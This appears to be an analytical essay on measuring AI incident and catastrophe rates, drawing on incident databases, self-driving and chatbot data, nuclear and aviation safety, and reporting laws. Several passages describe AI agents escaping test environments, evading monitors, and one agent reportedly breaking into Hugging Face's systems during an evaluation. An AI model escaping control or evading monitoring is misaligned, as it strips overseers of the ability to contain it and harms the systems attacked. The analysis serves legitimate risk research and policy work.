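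The rise from 233 to 362 is far too large to be due to chance. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD both rely heavily on news reports. Human editors check each entry in the database, which favors English-language media and dramatic cases, while the OECD's software searches news in many languages. A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey found a smaller change. The share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, although those that had incidents tended to have more of them in the second year.

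Journalists' interests also change. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that coverage of robot accidents fell after 2018 while reports about self-driving vehicles kept growing. The mix of incidents has changed again since then, in ways that a single total doesn't show. TIME reports that cases of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

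### What a count is made of

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported.

Exposure is the amount of activity that could lead to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. In the invented example below, reports rise from 100 to 180 for three different reasons.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Harms | Reports |
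|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second year, if people use AI more | 300 million | 5 | 12% | 1,500 | 180 |
| Second year, if AI is more dangerous | 100 million | 18 | 10% | 1,800 | 180 |
| Second year, if reporting improves | 100 million | 10 | 18% | 1,000 | 180 |

If AI use triples while each use becomes half as dangerous, total harm rises by 50%, and reports in this example rise by 80%. People concerned about the number of victims and people concerned about the safety of the technology could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. A test for a break in the number of reports would find one in every case.

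Calculating harm per use requires dividing incident counts by exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that self-driving cars are almost the only AI field in which anyone can measure exposure. Nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose them. In medicine, exposure could be counted in software outputs, decisions that clinicians make with the software's help, or patient encounters that involve it.

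The change in harm per use can depend on how use is counted. Suppose AI advice harms 10 of a hospital's 10,000 patients in each of two years, and the software produces 20 outputs per patient in the first year and 200 in the second. Harm per output falls by 90%, while harm per patient stays the same.

OECD (2026) researchers reported in a conference talk that the number of AI incidents was rising but that incidents were a stable share of all the AI-related events their monitor detected. This is evidence that harm isn't taking up a growing share of AI news, but it doesn't measure harm per use. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "event" as a cluster of news articles about the same happening. A stable share is therefore consistent with falling harm per use if AI use has grown faster than news coverage of it, and with rising harm per use if use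 has grown more slowly.

### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

California offers a rare chance to check news-based incident records against better ones, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used methods from epidemiology, where reports are also late and incomplete, to correct for reporting delays, adjust for exposure and media attention where they could, and assign each month a phase, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "endemic".

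The two records had little in common. The news-based database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. The phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. A change-point algorithm found three breaks in the news-based series and five in the official one, and only two dates coincided. For instance, only the official series had a break in August 2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the suspension of the operator Cruise.

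They also divided incidents by miles driven for the four years with mileage data. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles declined. They take this as a sign that growing use, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But a trend at least that strong would appear 27% of the time if the rate were constant, so the decline may be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone cannot determine the risk and that experts should interpret the data. They read the incident reports themselves, excluded Teslas because a human was supervising, and identified when Waymo and Cruise arrived on Californian roads and when Cruise left. This timing matched the period of greatest risk in the official record. However, the researchers assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents come from changes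 in mileage. An analyst testing whether harm per mile has changed can't start from that assumption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their method identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

Their second case has no official record to check against. They took 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025 and adjusted them for Google searches and for exposure. They estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. The algorithm detected a lasting rise starting in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and they still found the rise when they varied their settings.

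Two problems weaken this result. Stars reflect programmers' interest, which may grow much faster or slower than the number of deepfakes people make. The paper also links the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, too late to have caused it.

### Chatbots and self-harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately and compares how fast each has grown. It uses direct measurements where they exist, combines partial sources where they don't, and asks experts for a range when neither is available. It gives no answer if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

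Mengesha and colleagues' main case concerns people in the US who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it, whether or not anyone is hurt afterwards. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to all chatbots. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate that replies were unsatisfactory 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

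| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The number of harmful conversations appears to have risen while harm per conversation fell. In simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, harm per conversation fell as use grew in 59% of runs, and both rose in 10%. The direction was too unclear to classify in 32%.

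The incident databases were little help in measuring changes in harm per use. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But its estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described widespread problems instead of single cases.

The finding depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing by the number of conversations gives that share back. Errors in the user numbers largely cancel out, but errors in the tests still affect the result. So does the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, which may not be true of companion apps popular with teenagers.

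The method also fails where it would be most useful for judging catastrophic risk. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts. Abraham and colleagues did report a break for deepfakes, but only by using GitHub stars as a proxy for exposure.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

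Nuclear regulators also can't wait for severe accidents to happen before assessing the risk, so they study accident precursors, which are events that could have led to a severe accident if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a program for this since 1979. Its analysts take what happened as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

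Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. Its backup generators fail 1 time in 50, and a last cooling system fails 1 time in 20. The generators start and nobody is hurt, but the probability of severe damage, given the loss of power, was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. The analysts then add up such events:

estimated accident rate = sum of the conditional probabilities / years of operation.

If 100 reactors run for ten years and lose power 20 times in total, and each loss has a 0.001 probability of leading to an accident, the estimated rate of such accidents is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 per 100,000 reactor-years. If no accidents occurred in that period, the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, 150 times as high.

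The calculation requires a model of how accidents unfold, known failure rates for each safeguard, a full record of near misses, and knowledge of whether safeguards fail together. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and two safeguards remain, each of which misses such an agent 1 time in 50. If they fail independently, both miss it 1 time in 2,500. If the second misses half of the agents that get past the first, perhaps because both rely on similar monitoring software, both miss it 1 time in 100. Shared weaknesses are a particular worry with AI because an agent actively evading one monitor may be able to evade another in the same way.

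*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes such an event from July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. To treat this as a precursor, an analyst would need to know how many similar evaluations AI companies run, which safeguards failed, which held, and how likely the ones that held were to fail. Reports would have to include escapes that safeguards stopped, because those show how often the safeguards work.

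Reviewers would also have to grade events consistently. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, calculate severity from a shared model of the plant.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

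According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. New laws require some AI companies to report incidents, mostly after harm has occurred.

| Law | Status | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, longer for other harms | Only as background to a harmful incident |
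| EU, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | Not included |
| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |

The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or border control, from August 2026, but the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets out a postponement. The duty to report serious incidents involving these systems will probably have little effect before the new dates. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report should include patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A near miss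 on its own doesn't trigger a report.

It is unclear whether these rules cover an escape during testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The Act exempts research and testing of models that are not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes and attacks real systems. In California, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injures nobody would have to qualify on other grounds.

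New York adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. New York's law covers only models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's training compute is below that threshold, so some very widely used models may fall outside the law. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

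Researchers will see little of what companies report about AI incidents. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and neither California nor the EU requires their publication. In November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these laws would give outsiders the exposure figures they need to turn an incident count into a rate.

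### Which small harms are informative about catastrophes

Leaks in a chemical plant help forecast explosions only if both have the same causes, and the same is true of small harms and catastrophes from AI. The chatbot figures are a poor guide to catastrophic risk because OpenAI can train a model to respond better to people in distress without changing how much it could help someone design a pathogen. Scams are somewhat more relevant because they show how often criminals get around safeguards against misuse, but a scam requires much less skill than a biological attack.

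Escapes from testing are more informative about a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system, because the early steps could be the same. But they are rare, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tests ended without one.

Total incidents could fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose careless errors by AI systems cause 1,000 small accidents a year, and there is a 0.1% annual chance that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe. A more capable model then makes 90% fewer errors but is twice as useful to an attacker. Accidents fall to 100 a year, while the annual chance of a catastrophe rises to 0.2%. A test for a structural break in the incident count would detect the drop in accidents but not the higher chance of a catastrophe.

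## Whether a break in AI capability implies a break in the catastrophe rate

AI capability has probably grown faster since 2024, but nobody can yet measure what this has done to the catastrophe rate. Splitting the rate into four factors makes the link between the two easier to examine:

catastrophe rate = exposure × dangerous events per unit of exposure × chance that safeguards fail × chance of escalation.

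A dangerous event is one that could do serious harm if nothing stopped it, such as an AI agent trying to escape from a test or a user asking for help with a pathogen. Escalation means the harm spreads until it has killed 1% of humanity. In the invented example below, AI agents carry out 1 billion tasks a year until a much more capable model arrives and the number of tasks quadruples.

| | Tasks per year | Dangerous events per million tasks | Safeguards fail | Escalation after a failure | Catastrophes per year |
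|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 billion | 1 | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.002 |
| New model, if danger outruns safeguards | 4 billion | 1 | 2% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.04 |
| New model, if safeguards keep pace | 4 billion | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.002 |
| New model, if safeguards improve faster | 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.2% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.0004 |

The same gain in capability could raise the catastrophe rate 20-fold, leave it unchanged or cut it to a fifth, and benchmark scores would be the same in all three cases.

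Most of the factors could rise or fall as AI improves. A better model makes fewer careless errors, but it also makes dangerous projects feasible for more people. It can help a monitor catch a misbehaving agent or help the agent evade the monitor. Averages can also mislead, because safeguards that stop 99.5% of all dangerous events might stop only half of the few that could escalate. A serious estimate would require separately calculating the rate for each kind of danger, such as engineered pathogens or loss of control, and adding up the results.

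The catastrophe rate could also jump without any break in capability. Suppose some danger appears only once models score 31 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than they do now. Models would take 3.7 years to gain those points at the pace before 2024, and two years at the faster pace since then. The catastrophe rate would jump at that score in either case, and the faster pace would only bring the date forward.

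### Aviation

Commercial aviation shows that a technology can become far more capable and more widely used while doing less harm. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 1.8 million jet flights for 1965 and 35.2 million for 2025. Jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Werfelman, in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Airbus puts the rate for 2025 at 0.09. At the 1959 rate, the flights of 2025 would have produced more than 1,200 fatal accidents, but Airbus counts three. (It leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause.)

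Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades. Departures rose by 22% and fatal accidents per departure fell by 60%, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved.

New technology seems to have caused part of the improvement. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third added electronic displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of fatal crashes in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground was 87% lower than the second's. The fourth added computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits, and fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 91%. Engineers had designed these new capabilities to address the main causes of death. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of technology, though, because accident rates also differ between airlines. IATA (2026) reports 0.72 accidents per million flights for its member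 airlines and 3.09 for others.

The aviation record is less reassuring about catastrophes. Boeing lists 645 fatal accidents since 1959, which gave the industry many chances to learn. The harm from a crash also can't easily spread beyond the people on board and those nearby. And Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action from its count, which therefore omits the attacks of September 11, 2001, that killed almost 3,000 people, so even an excellent accident record provides very little evidence about deliberate misuse.

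### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has a more mixed record. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and incidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, counting $6 million for every death. They found that the rate per reactor of events costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s onward and dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986. It has since stayed roughly stable, and they estimate the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one event a year worldwide.

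The choice of denominator matters here, as it does for AI incidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted incidents per year without adjusting for the number of reactors. That count averaged 0.55 before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, 3.6 between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly above 2 afterwards. The raw count rose a lot around 1979, while the rate per reactor was falling.

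The cost of accidents changed at a different time from their frequency. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. There was no similar change after Chernobyl, and costs followed almost the same distribution in the 1980s as afterwards. On the power law that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to the events after Three Mile Island, accidents ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima, in 2011, accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. The industry made accidents rarer and the typical accident less costly, but it did not prevent the worst ones.

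The evidence for the heavier tail is weaker than it looks. A test gives a p-value of 0.015 for the change in costs, but Wheatley and colleagues chose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing a change on a chart, so the chance of a false alarm is higher than 1.5%. They also suspect that operators reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer. And a few disasters dominate the data. In the same researchers' larger dataset, from *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the total cost.

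Even the current risk is uncertain because there have been so few large accidents. The 2015 analysis gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the 2016 paper put the period at 60 to 150 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016) puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50%. The average yearly cost is about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, but $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly can.

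In both industries, much of the improvement came from studying accidents. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England led engineers to put several barriers between radioactive material and the outside world, and Three Mile Island led to realistic control-room simulators for individual plants. No accident in either industry came close to killing 1% of humanity, so people survived to apply the lessons. AI developers can learn the same way only if small, informative accidents happen before the worst ones.

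### Keeping the historical rate until outcomes change

One response to this uncertainty is to keep using the historical rate until the record of catastrophes shows that it has changed. That rate already reflects how people coped with industrialization and nuclear weapons. Predictions based on causal mechanisms often fail. For example, the kinds of flood that happen often have tended to become smaller even as extreme rainfall increased.

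The nearest published argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In their view, people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that new capabilities affect the world only after companies build products and organizations learn to use them, which leaves time to add safeguards. In terms of the four factors, they expect exposure to grow slowly and safeguards to improve along the way.

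*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The argument from slow adoption is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital may take ten years to let AI make decisions about patients, but someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one capable model and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

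Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable reference class exists for extinction caused by AI, so they would not endorse extrapolating from old catastrophes either. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class. Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism give an average of about 0.005%, and earlier inventions that seemed threatening give about 4%. The estimates based on inventions alone range from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on how one counts the threatening ones.

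Freitas-Groff still finds the exercise useful because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. This can help people see where they disagree, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

The biggest weakness of waiting for outcomes is that a doubling of the rate would take centuries to detect, and even a tenfold rise would become clear only after several catastrophes. Anyone who keeps using the historical rate therefore needs to accept other evidence that it has changed, or they will in effect ignore all but the largest breaks.

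### Treating a known change of mechanism as enough

Hydrologists adjust their flood estimates when a city paves over a river basin, without waiting for new flood data. People who expect AI to raise the catastrophe rate can likewise argue from a change in the causes of catastrophes, before the rate itself has changed. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt argues from traits that AI shares with pathogens and armies, and suggests that AI could surpass people at coordination. Humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, but developers might train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size.

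Steinhardt also examines why some species wiped out others. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce. Human hunters ate many kinds of food, so their numbers held up while large mammals disappeared. The losses were mildest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defenses. On this analogy, the most dangerous newcomer is one that doesn't depend on its victims and arrives before they can adapt.

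AI does not yet fit the first half of that description, since it relies on people to make chips and run power stations. This dependence offers some protection against AI acting on its own, but none against people misusing it. The second half is a good reason to worry about a break in capability, because faster progress leaves less time to build defenses.

Shared traits suggest which way the rate might move, but not how far. Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet since 1988 without causing a catastrophe. Steinhardt also mentions that AI could lower the rate by speeding up research that prevents famines and, if it makes people richer, by reducing political unrest.

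In 2026 critics also complained that the claim "AI is different" has become impossible to refute. When they point to earlier technologies, defenders reply that none was superintelligent, and when they point to the record of current models, defenders reply that the danger comes from future ones. The complaint is fair against anyone who can't name an observation that would change their mind. But it doesn't show that the claim is false, because a new danger would also have no precedent.

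The normal-technology thesis is also hard to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the thesis as a causal framework rather than any specific effect that AI might have, and says that many readers find it almost tautological. The original essay is easier to test than the framework alone because it also makes a prediction about AI's foreseeable future.

### Averaging over the possibilities

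Someone who finds neither argument decisive can give each possibility a weight. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the rate stays at 0.02 catastrophes a year, a 15% chance that it falls to 0.01 and a 25% chance that it rises to 0.1. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years is then

0.60 × 18% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.25 × 63% = 28%,

compared with 18% at the historical rate. More than half of the 28% comes from a rise that the forecaster considers unlikely.

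Narayanan and Kapoor object that such weights are only guesses. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. We can't tell from track records who is right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

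This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's exact number. But forecasters who keep the historical rate give a break a weight of zero, and those who rely on mechanisms alone give it a weight of one. Both weights are harder to defend than 25%. Averaging is the most reasonable of these approaches, provided that forecasters publish their weights and say in advance what would change them.

### Evidence that should change each estimate

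Each side could commit to tests that don't require a catastrophe.

| Approach | Evidence for a higher rate | Evidence against a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the historical rate | Safeguards fail more often in independent tests of the most dangerous uses, or an AI accident kills tens of thousands of people | Safeguards fail less often as use grows, and near-miss records are complete |
| Rely on mechanisms | Trials show that AI helps novices complete the hardest steps in making a pathogen, or an escaped agent survives for weeks without human help | Agents that copy themselves and coordinate are in wide use for five years, and safeguards contain every escape |
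| Average over both | Any event that the forecaster had called more likely if a break has occurred | The same event fails to happen |

Such tests need numbers and dates. Suppose the forecaster who gave a 25% chance of a rise thinks the yearly chance that an AI agent survives outside its developer's control for a month is 40% if the rate has risen and 10% if it has not. One such escape should raise the forecaster's estimate from 25% to 57%, so a year without one should lower it, in this case to 18%. A year without a reported escape is evidence only if developers would have reported one, which current law doesn't guarantee.

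### Acting before anyone can detect a break

A statistical test shows whether the data establish a break. A government deciding on a precaution has to compare costs and benefits instead, and it should act when

probability of a break × loss avoided if there is one > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, and a break would add 0.01 catastrophes a year. No test could detect a break of this size for centuries. A precaution that prevents a tenth of the extra catastrophes avoids an expected loss of $100 billion a year if the break is real. If the precaution costs $10 billion a year, it is worthwhile if the probability of a break exceeds 10%. But if it prevents only one in a thousand of the extra catastrophes, it isn't worth $10 billion a year even if the break is certain.

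Waiting makes sense when better evidence will arrive soon and cheaply. For catastrophes, the evidence that would settle the matter consists of more catastrophes.

An assessment of a policy should count everything that people would give up. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of restrictions on openly released AI models, which would take away something many people and companies value. Those affected are entitled to a better explanation than a speculative probability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops this argument. Downes, who disagrees with it, quotes its main objections: extraordinary measures tend to target anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypass normal government processes.

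The essay recommends making society more resilient instead. Many such measures easily pass the cost-benefit test because they are useful with or without a break. A stockpile of protective masks, for example, also helps in a natural epidemic. LawAI makes a related argument for policies that keep a government's options open while it is deeply uncertain about what AI will be able to do.

The rule is least reliable when the loss is enormous and its probability is tiny. If the precaution in the example cost $100 million a year, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. The decision could then depend on whether the chance of a break is 1% or one in a million, and track records can't resolve that kind of disagreement. If the precaution cost $10 billion a year, neither probability would justify it.

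Acting early also makes the historical record harder to interpret. If precautions work, the catastrophe rate could stay near 0.02 a year even though the danger has risen. Governments might then think AI had changed nothing and drop the precautions that kept the rate low. To tell whether precautions were working or the danger had never risen, they would need records of how often safeguards had stopped a dangerous event.
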